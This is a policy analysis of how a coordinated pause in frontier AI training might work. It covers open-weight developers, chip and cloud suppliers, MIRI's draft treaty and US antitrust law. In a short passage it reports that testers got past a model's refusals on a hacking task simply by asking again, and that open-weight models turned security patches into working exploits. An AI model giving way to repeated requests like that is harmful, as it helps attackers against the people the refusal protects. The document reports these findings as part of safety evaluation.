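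### Would the lag grow or shrink during a pause?

Open-weight developers would probably slow down once the leaders stopped releasing models for them to imitate. The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, measuring how far it got in turning each into a working attack. The Decoder reports that leading American models averaged about 76% and Kimi K3 was far behind, although it beat GLM-5.2. It suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible because a developer can copy only what a rival's model will show it, and closed labs try to stop their models from writing attacks. If so, a paused group's lead may be largest in the abilities that worry people most.

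A shortage of computing power would probably hold them back too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative.

But training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year. In a 2024 paper, researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and elsewhere analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, the compute needed to match the paused leaders would fall by about 40% during a six-month pause and about 65% during a one-year pause. Across the confidence interval, the one-year reduction would range from about 45% to 81%.

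That estimate covers pretraining in an earlier period and leaves out the later shift to step-by-step reasoning. Comparing individual models in Epoch AI's data gives a much wider range. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 than GPT-4 had in March 2023 and used about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed halved roughly every eight months. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. Better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain that. Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models or concentrated on public tests, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute may be wrong. A paused lab would lose its lead if the explanation were better algorithms or learning from other companies' models, but not if it were a focus on public tests or a wrong estimate.

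Staff may also leave a paused lab for a developer outside the agreement. A researcher who joined a lab to train the world's best model has little reason to stay while it trains nothing, and California, where most of the big American labs are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses. Even those who take no files bring their knowledge of which methods work.

For a pause of a few months, the lack of new models to copy probably matters most, so the lag could well grow. Over a year or more, cheaper training and departing staff seem likely to outweigh that lack and shrink the lag. A long pause would also have to deal with many more people running capable models themselves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Running a model at home is far easier than training one, and no agreement between developers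 could reach the people who do it.

### Should small developers be exempt?

If every developer with a good model had to sign, an agreement could easily need dozens of signatures, and most of those developers could not overtake the leaders if they tried. Exempting the small developers prevents any of them from blocking the agreement and saves the expense of checking them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects to Amodei's proposed law because of its cost. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of the revenue of a lab that earns $50 billion a year and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Sacks also thinks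 the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

This is a good objection to making everyone prove that they comply, but it applies less to the pause itself. Pausing would be an odd way to capture a market, because a lab that stops training gives up future sales, and the leader has the most to give up. The start-up in the example would also pay nothing under Anthropic's proposed federal rule, because it falls below the financial thresholds. The Code, a newsletter's archive of posts on X, includes one written on Anthropic's behalf. Its writer says the company would like to pace the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", and argues that this hurts the frontier labs' business and helps their challengers.

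According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather have the labs slow down voluntarily and be held accountable through product liability. Liability does not need a size threshold, since a small company that causes harm can be sued like a big one. But a court normally acts after the harm, and the victim of a modified open-weight model may never discover who modified it.

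Safety advocates reply that small and modified models can also be dangerous. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that further training can remove the guardrails from a published model, and that many open-weight developers include few in the first place. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

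Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in the article says that attackers still adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

The strength of the safety argument against an exemption depends on what the pause is for. Criminals can already use GLM-5.3, and halting frontier training would not change that. If the aim is to prevent runaway self-improvement, a small company that adapts an existing model for a bank hardly matters, but a company with a strong model and a large supply of chips does, whatever its revenue.

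An exemption therefore has to depend on what a developer can do. The White House has instead based one on the type of model. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exempt models as cheaper. If a pause copied this exemption without a limit on capability, a frontier lab could avoid pausing by publishing its weights, which it could not undo.

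A ceiling based on compute would not work much better. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each trained with between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt all three, even though the developers of such models are the ones that limit how long the others can pause. The ceiling therefore has to be a level of measured capability, even though capability is hard to measure.

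### Where Meta stands

Meta is on every list of companies that a pause might include, but its leaders disagree in public. On the day its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

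Days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Willison quotes the letter's argument that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Google and OpenAI among the signatories and Anthropic as the most prominent company that refused to sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

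Meta no longer publishes all its models. It published Llama 2 in 2023, but it offers Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, only through its own service. The company could stop frontier training without abandoning its position on open weights, because the letter concerned the right to publish models and did not rule out a pause in training them. Zuckerberg's remarks suggest he would still resist a pause, and more strongly if the agreement also restricted publication.

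### Required, exempt or delayed

Suppose four closed labs each have an 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, independently of each other. The chance that all four agree is about 41%. If three open-weight developers must also join, and each independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and real companies influence each other, but requiring reluctant developers to join makes an agreement much less likely. If they did join, the pause could last much longer, because the developers a few months behind would have stopped as well.

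A ceiling would let those developers continue until they reached the level at which the leaders had stopped. They could sign at the start, as the two governments might with a joint red line, and give up nothing until they reached that level. If all of them then stopped, the four-month lag would affect when they joined the leaders at the ceiling, but it would no longer limit how long the pause could last.

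If a pause began without the open-weight developers, the leading labs would lose their lead. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A lab that stopped while competitors caught up at such prices could lose many customers, so fewer labs might agree to stop. Removing the open-weight developers' vetoes therefore helps the pause start only if the closed labs can bear that loss.

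Open-weight developers may also refuse to stop at a ceiling that others have set. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objects to Scott Alexander's fallback plan, in which the safety-minded labs race ahead before they pause. He thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate, and he has some sympathy for the open-weight labs in China. A developer that shares his view would want a say in where the ceiling is and some assurance that the leaders will not resume as soon as it reaches that ceiling.

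The third treatment delays publication without restricting training. If an open-weight model normally matches the frontier after four months, delaying the release of its weights by six months would give defenders ten months to prepare. The developer could also cancel the release if tests during the wait found something dangerous. A delay restricts the developer less than a halt, though it is still a serious disadvantage for a company that attracts users by publishing early. If each of the three had a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone signs would be about 9%.

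Delaying a model's release does not stop its developer from using it privately to build a better one, so the paused labs' lead would still shrink at the same rate. A delay also requires someone to evaluate the model before release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* also proposes independent evaluations, but as part of a plan to encourage releases. American labs would commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. That schedule would have to stop during a pause, or the paused labs would be supplying outsiders with models to build on.

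| Treatment | Chance that the pause starts | Value once it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Required participant | Very low if several must join | High, although published copies remain in use |
| Exempt below a capability ceiling | Higher, if the leaders accept losing their lead | High if developers stop at the ceiling; otherwise the pause lasts a few months at most |
| Delay on publishing weights | Lower than with a ceiling | Slows the spread of new models but not the developer's own progress |

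The best arrangement is probably a ceiling on training combined with a delay in releasing models that come close to it. Most small developers would have no duties, and the few that approached the frontier would have to submit to testing before they published anything. The pause should be able to start before the delay is agreed, because otherwise one reluctant developer could block the pause.

A developer that never signed could ignore both rules. It would need many chips to train past the ceiling, which gives chip suppliers some power over it, but it needs hardly any to publish a model it has already trained.

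## Should chip makers and cloud companies be parties?

Very few companies can supply the chips needed to train past an agreed ceiling. If those companies refused to supply them, a lab that had not signed the agreement would struggle to train a frontier model.

### From lithography machines to the lab

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

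Factories called foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies designed. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, far ahead of Samsung and China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That share covers all chips, including those for phones and televisions. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three makers of it.

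Chip design is a little less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, and China's Huawei and Cambricon. Scher and colleagues credit Nvidia with the vast majority of AI chips, but that may overstate its share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's TPU chips provide as much computing power as almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is nearly a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

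| Stage | Number of firms | Latest shares |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | ASML 100% |
| Foundries | 10 firms take 96.5% of revenue | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026, rounded) |
| Chip design | 6 main designers | Nvidia the largest; Google's TPUs nearly 20% of computing power |
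| Ownership of AI chips | 5 firms own 71% | Google about 25%; the others are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (end of 2025) |
| Use by frontier labs | 5 large American labs | OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million, SpaceX's AI lab 0.62 million (end of 2025) |

The lab figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Together the five labs used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide. More than 60% of the world's AI computing power was therefore outside these labs, which leaves many chips for an outsider with enough money to bid for.

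### Required participant, enforcer or bystander

If suppliers were required participants, the pause could not start until they signed. This would give ASML, TSMC and Nvidia a veto, although none of them is a leading developer of AI models. If three suppliers, each with a 50% chance of signing, were added to the four closed labs in the earlier example, the chance that everyone agrees would fall from about 41% to about 5%. A short pause would gain almost nothing from requiring them, since a lithography machine that ASML withholds today affects only the chips that a factory would have made later.

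A supplier could instead act as an enforcer, withholding computing power from outsiders once the labs have stopped. How quickly this works depends on the supplier's place in the supply chain. A cloud company can end a rental and stop a training run the same day. A chip designer can hold back only its next deliveries, and a foundry's refusal takes months to affect customers. The effects of refusals further up the chain last longer, though. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years, whereas the equipment for making them can produce chips for many years. A six-month pause therefore depends much more on the cloud companies than on ASML, and the reverse is true for a pause of many years.

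A cloud company could enforce the pause against a developer outside the agreement without cutting off that developer's customers. With current methods, the chips in a training run have to exchange far more data than chips that only serve a finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow network cables, which would allow the developer to run its models but not to train large ones.

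Cloud companies, however, can cut off only developers that rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have called for a slower pace, rent nearly all of theirs, but Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers. If one of those three stayed outside the agreement, no cloud company could switch off its training run, and suppliers could only refuse to sell it more chips. Suppliers that agreed with each other to do so might also break the law on boycotts.

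If chip makers and cloud companies have no obligations under the agreement, they will keep selling chips and computing capacity to anyone who pays, including the capacity that the paused labs have given up.

### Where the chips go when a lab stops

A lab the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI split its computing power that year roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers, so such a lab would have about 850,000 for each. A final training run takes up only part of the research half. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. Suppose the lab stops a run on 200,000 H100-equivalents.

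At first, a paused lab keeps paying rent on idle chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. If a tenth of that capacity stood idle for six months, the company would waste $2.5 billion, so it would quickly look for another use for the chips.

The lab's most obvious use for the freed chips is its existing products. Moving all 200,000 to serving customers would give it nearly a quarter more capacity for faster answers or higher usage limits. The added revenue would make the pause cheaper, so a reluctant lab may be more willing to sign if the agreement allows this. But the same chips could also run hundreds of thousands of copies of the lab's best model on AI research. If the agreement stops only training, the lab could use the chips from a cancelled run for a large automated research project and resume training later with better methods.

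A lab that can't use all the chips it rents may sublet them or return them to the cloud company, which will rent them to another customer, who could easily be a rival. SpaceX already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so if SpaceX's own lab paused and Anthropic did not, the idle chips could end up training Claude. Suppose the freed capacity lets outsiders advance 25% faster. By the earlier formula, a group with a nine-month lead and a three-month reserve could pause for just under five months instead of six.

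The cloud company might also keep the chips for its own use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have divisions that work on their own large AI models.

A lab that expects a long pause will order less capacity for the following year, but this may not reduce the number of chips made. TrendForce reports that TSMC's production lines for its 3-nanometre and 4- and 5-nanometre chips were fully booked. When customers are queuing, another takes the place of one that drops out. Production falls only if enough large buyers cut their orders together, which also makes chips cheaper for buyers outside the agreement.

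A paused lab can prevent resale of the computing capacity it rents by keeping the lease and agreeing not to sublet, which doesn't require its supplier to sign the agreement. If keeping the lease costs too much, the cloud company has to promise not to rent the released chips to anyone for training above the ceiling. Five contracts would cover most of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

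### Suppliers with an interest in the outcome

Google develops frontier models, designs chips and rents out computing power. It owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which DeepMind probably uses about a third. Google could pause DeepMind and recover some of the cost by renting out DeepMind's chips. It also partly owns Anthropic, a competitor, and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. As an enforcer, Google would be deciding whether to cut off that supply.

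Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. If Anthropic paused, Amazon might collect less rent and see its stake lose value. If only OpenAI paused, Anthropic could win customers, which would increase both Amazon's rent and the value of its stake. Amazon therefore has reason to want OpenAI's duties read strictly and Anthropic's leniently, while Microsoft has the opposite interest. Neither company should have a say in deciding whether a lab has stopped.

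Nvidia mainly wants customers to keep buying its chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. If they put off a fifth of their purchases, Nvidia would lose about a tenth of that revenue unless other buyers stepped in. Chips released by a paused lab would also compete with new ones. The loss might be modest if the labs moved most of their chips to serving customers, since demand for that could keep growing. But Nvidia also earns money from buyers outside the agreement, so it is poorly suited to enforcing a pause voluntarily. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reports that Anthropic's 2025 request for stronger controls on chip exports put it at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft.

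A firm that is both a developer and a supplier should count once towards the participation threshold, as a developer, because the threshold is meant to ensure that enough labs stop. If an agreement needed four participants and counted Google's lab, cloud business and chip business separately, Google and one other lab could meet the threshold while every other developer carried on. Google's signature should still bind the whole company, with one set of duties for DeepMind and another for the cloud and chip businesses. Otherwise Google could stop training Gemini and sell the computing capacity to a developer outside the agreement without breaching it.

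Double counting is also a risk with a threshold based on computing power, because a chip that Google owns and Anthropic rents could appear in both companies' totals. Assigning each chip to the lab that uses it avoids this and better reflects what a pause would stop.

### The widest version: MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers almost the entire supply chain. It bans large training runs everywhere and is meant to last until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially for decades. The parties are states, led by the United States and China, and a technical body carries out the treaty's rules. Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies would not sign the treaty but would be bound by their governments' laws, so no supplier would have a veto.

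| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training above 10^23 FLOP of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Declaring existing clusters | Within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
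| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval |
| Selling AI chips to another party | Presumption of approval |
| Selling chip-making equipment to another party | Needs the consent of both the United States and China |
| Selling either to a non-party | Presumption of denial |

These limits are very low. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in European law and a hundredth of the one in California's. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took at least four times as much computation to train as the ceiling allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and by the end of that year OpenAI was using about 100,000 times as much computing power.

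The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed, a realistic but optimistic rate, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore do small projects unobserved, but a banned project would be impractically slow.

Better training methods would undermine this. The draft assumes the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, fewer than two H100s could then do what 16 can do now, and inspectors would have to search for clusters small enough to fit under a desk. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. A short pause between labs could work without such severe measures. The 120 days allowed for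 declaring chips would take up two-thirds of a six-month pause.

Non-parties would lose chip deliveries, and parties could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If a non-party appeared to be building superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips located in member countries, but Scher and colleagues say a later version of the agreement could ban this too.

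The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that the consequences of leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea from building weapons. Another difficulty is that Taiwan makes most of the relevant chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a state party. Under the draft, Taiwan would instead declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear facilities.

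### Would trade restrictions persuade outsiders to join?

The best-known model for the draft's treatment of non-parties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It needed enough ratifications to take effect, and it also had rules to discourage countries from staying out. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits. A similar exception would suit Taiwan in a chip agreement.

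The restrictions cost outsiders more as membership grew, because each new party left them one fewer country to trade with. Every country eventually joined, although cheap substitutes and financial help for poorer countries also made joining easier.

Suppose access to AI chips is worth 10 a year to a country considering a chip agreement, and it would lose 4 by obeying the limits. If it imports all its chips, it loses 10 and saves 4 by staying out, so it should join. If it can make 70% of the chips it needs, it loses only 3 by staying out, so it should refuse. The threat of cutting off its imports stops working once the country can supply 60% of its own needs.

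China still appears well short of that for advanced AI chips. Huawei's capacity is a small fraction of Nvidia's, according to an estimate cited by Anthropic. SMIC's 5.4% share of foundry revenue includes sales of many ordinary chips. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the general memory market from 4% to 10% in a year, but Counterpoint Research does not list it among makers of high-bandwidth memory. China's position is harder to judge because Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing power leave out smuggled chips.

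China's dependence gives the United States less leverage than it seems to, because Washington already withholds many of the best chips and cannot threaten to cut off what it does not supply. The United States could offer to lift its controls if China joined, as the draft does for chips. But China could not then use those chips for frontier training. The offer may appeal to China if it mainly wants to run AI services, but much less if it wants to overtake the American labs.

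American proposals have tended to treat chip controls as a way to stay ahead. The Decoder describes Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny their adversaries access. Such controls may slow an outsider, but they give it a reason to join a pause only if joining would end them. They also encourage the outsider to build its own chip industry, which would make the threat of withholding chips less effective.

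Existing stockpiles of chips further weaken the comparison with the ozone treaty. Industries that relied on the banned chemicals needed regular new supplies, so a trade ban affected them fairly soon, whereas AI chips keep working for years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, in about a month. A country or company that already had that many chips could keep training throughout a six-month pause despite an embargo.

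Trade restrictions could therefore encourage countries to join, much as they did under the ozone treaty, if those countries have no advanced chip industry and expect the agreement to last for years. They would do little to bring in China, and would have no quick effect on a developer that owns its chips. Parties could press such a developer by refusing to buy its AI services, as the ozone treaty's parties refused to buy refrigerators from non-parties, but this would not work on a military project or a model that anyone can download. For a pause of a few months, the useful restriction is on cloud rental, which the MIRI draft leaves open to non-parties.

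## Which companies may lawfully agree to pause together?

If cloud companies jointly refused to serve an outsider, the outsider could sue them under competition law. Customers of the paused labs could also sue the labs. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the four companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

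### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Price fixing is the best-known example. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit what they produce the same way, because customers can no longer turn to a rival for something better or cheaper.

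A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit production. If five labs stop developing new models, none has to worry that a rival will win its subscribers with a better one. Labs that only wanted to protect their profits might sign the same document as labs that were afraid of their own technology.

Plaintiffs who win such a case recover three times their losses, and each member of the unlawful agreement is liable for the whole amount. Suppose ten million subscribers each lose $1 a month during a six-month pause. They lose $60 million, so the damages are $180 million. A small lab with 5% of these subscribers accounts for $3 million of the losses, but the plaintiffs could collect all $180 million from it, and federal law gives it no right to recover a share from the other labs. For its size, a small lab therefore takes a much bigger legal risk by joining than Google does.

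The labs would reply that they had paused for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned members from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It called the attempt "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for one.

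The subscribers use much the same reasoning. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

### The Lawfare analysis and its critics

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, examined Anthropic's June offer three months before the lawsuit. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the form of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. A lab that pauses alone does not violate section 1, which requires an agreement, but he expects a lone pause to achieve little. The commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a joint pause work are also evidence of an agreement.

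Felstead applied this to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed safety test triggers the pause. Labs that formally agree with each other to stop risk per se illegality. They have a better defence if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, although one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.

Felstead is less sure how a court would treat a closely monitored pause. The catastrophes it is meant to prevent would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the labs, and a judge might make some allowance for that. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who aren't bound by federal promises of leniency. He thinks the lawyers could have good reason to advise against signing even if the labs would eventually win.

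*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which he quotes on the general rule against limiting output, may leave slightly more room for such limits than he suggests. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a league cannot offer its sport at all without some joint rules, but the NCAA still lost. Labs would find it hard even to get the rule of reason applied, since each already sells AI without any joint limit on development.

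David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and help competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under this doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that competitors reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. Joint safety testing could be such a project, so the doctrine might cover a short halt while testers examine a dangerous model. A six-month halt in all frontier training would be harder to justify as part of a joint project, unless the labs spent those months on joint safety research.

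John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the labs have put themselves in a difficult position by presenting the slowdown as the goal. He thinks they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight, a law firm, similarly prefers an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each lab decides its own timetable, according to its guide *AI Pacing Agreements*. This is sensible legal advice, but such an agreement would not commit any lab to pause.

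Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "safety cooperation". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him and then distinguishes sharing reports of attacks or vulnerabilities, which the agencies have long accepted, from discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development. Sharing the reasons for a pause is probably much less legally risky for labs than agreeing to pause.

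### How the choice of participants changes the risk

A pact of all the leading labs would leave customers with the fewest alternatives, so it would do worst under the rule of reason. Market share matters a lot in that analysis. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations when it advised the agencies on new guidance. If five labs had equal market shares, even two would exceed that threshold with a combined 40%. In the earlier five-lab example, a pause was worthwhile only if at least four labs joined. A pause large enough to work is therefore likely to be too large for a safe harbour based on market share.

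Leaving smaller rivals out of a pact could lower or raise its legal risk. If they are exempt from the pause and remain free to train and sell better models, customers have alternatives. This helps under the rule of reason, though it is no defence if a court finds the agreement illegal per se. The risk grows if smaller companies have no part in writing the rules but must obey those the leading labs write. AI Central points out that a company which helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model can pass it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

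An agreement that suppliers will refuse to serve outsiders adds a group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with someone. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had denied its gas burner a seal of approval after unfair tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. A pause might require cloud companies to cut off a developer because a body run by its rivals had judged it unsafe, which would put them in a similar position to the gas companies.

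The Court later narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). The rule now applies mainly when the boycotters have market power or control something that competitors need, the same traits that make chip and cloud companies useful as enforcers. A supplier acting alone is much freer to choose its customers, although a dominant one must still obey monopoly law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction than about competition between AI models.

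A paused lab can promise its cloud supplier not to sublet the capacity it rents. This is legally safer than a boycott because courts normally judge restrictions between buyers and sellers by the rule of reason. The labs would lose much of that advantage if they agreed with each other to demand such clauses from every supplier.

Companies run the least antitrust risk when each decides independently to pause. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. But companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The Court inferred a conspiracy because each distributor went along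 knowing that the plan called for joint action.

The subscribers' case partly resembles this one. Amodei publicly asked his rivals to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs' difficulty is showing what exactly the rivals agreed to do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post, in which he says "we need to pace the frontier" but promises only to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't limit anybody's output. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which the employees asked the government to act, but say they don't object to companies requesting regulation or an antitrust exemption.

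A conditional promise to pause is legally riskier than a unilateral pause because it invites rivals to accept it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue such an invitation even if no rival accepts. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a public call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only competitor, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's June text was far vaguer and had nothing to do with prices, but "we will stop if you do" has the same form. A lab avoids this problem if it pauses regardless of what its rivals do, as Anthropic did when it stopped pretraining for six weeks, but it then has no assurance that they will pause too.

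### What governments can authorise

Encouragement from officials does not by itself make an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval could not give them immunity that Congress had not authorised.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. State law can sometimes protect private agreements from federal antitrust claims, but only if the state has a clear policy of allowing them and actively supervises them. A statement by five legislators does not establish such a policy or provide supervision, so it does not give labs this protection.

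Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the antitrust division says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The companies choose the participants and describe them in the request. A group that expects to grow should also include its admission rule, because the letter covers only the plan the division has seen. In 2020 the division cleared several drug companies to exchange information about manufacturing Covid-19 antibody treatments, but those companies wanted to increase production, whereas a pause would restrict development. Private plaintiffs could still sue even if the letter were favourable.

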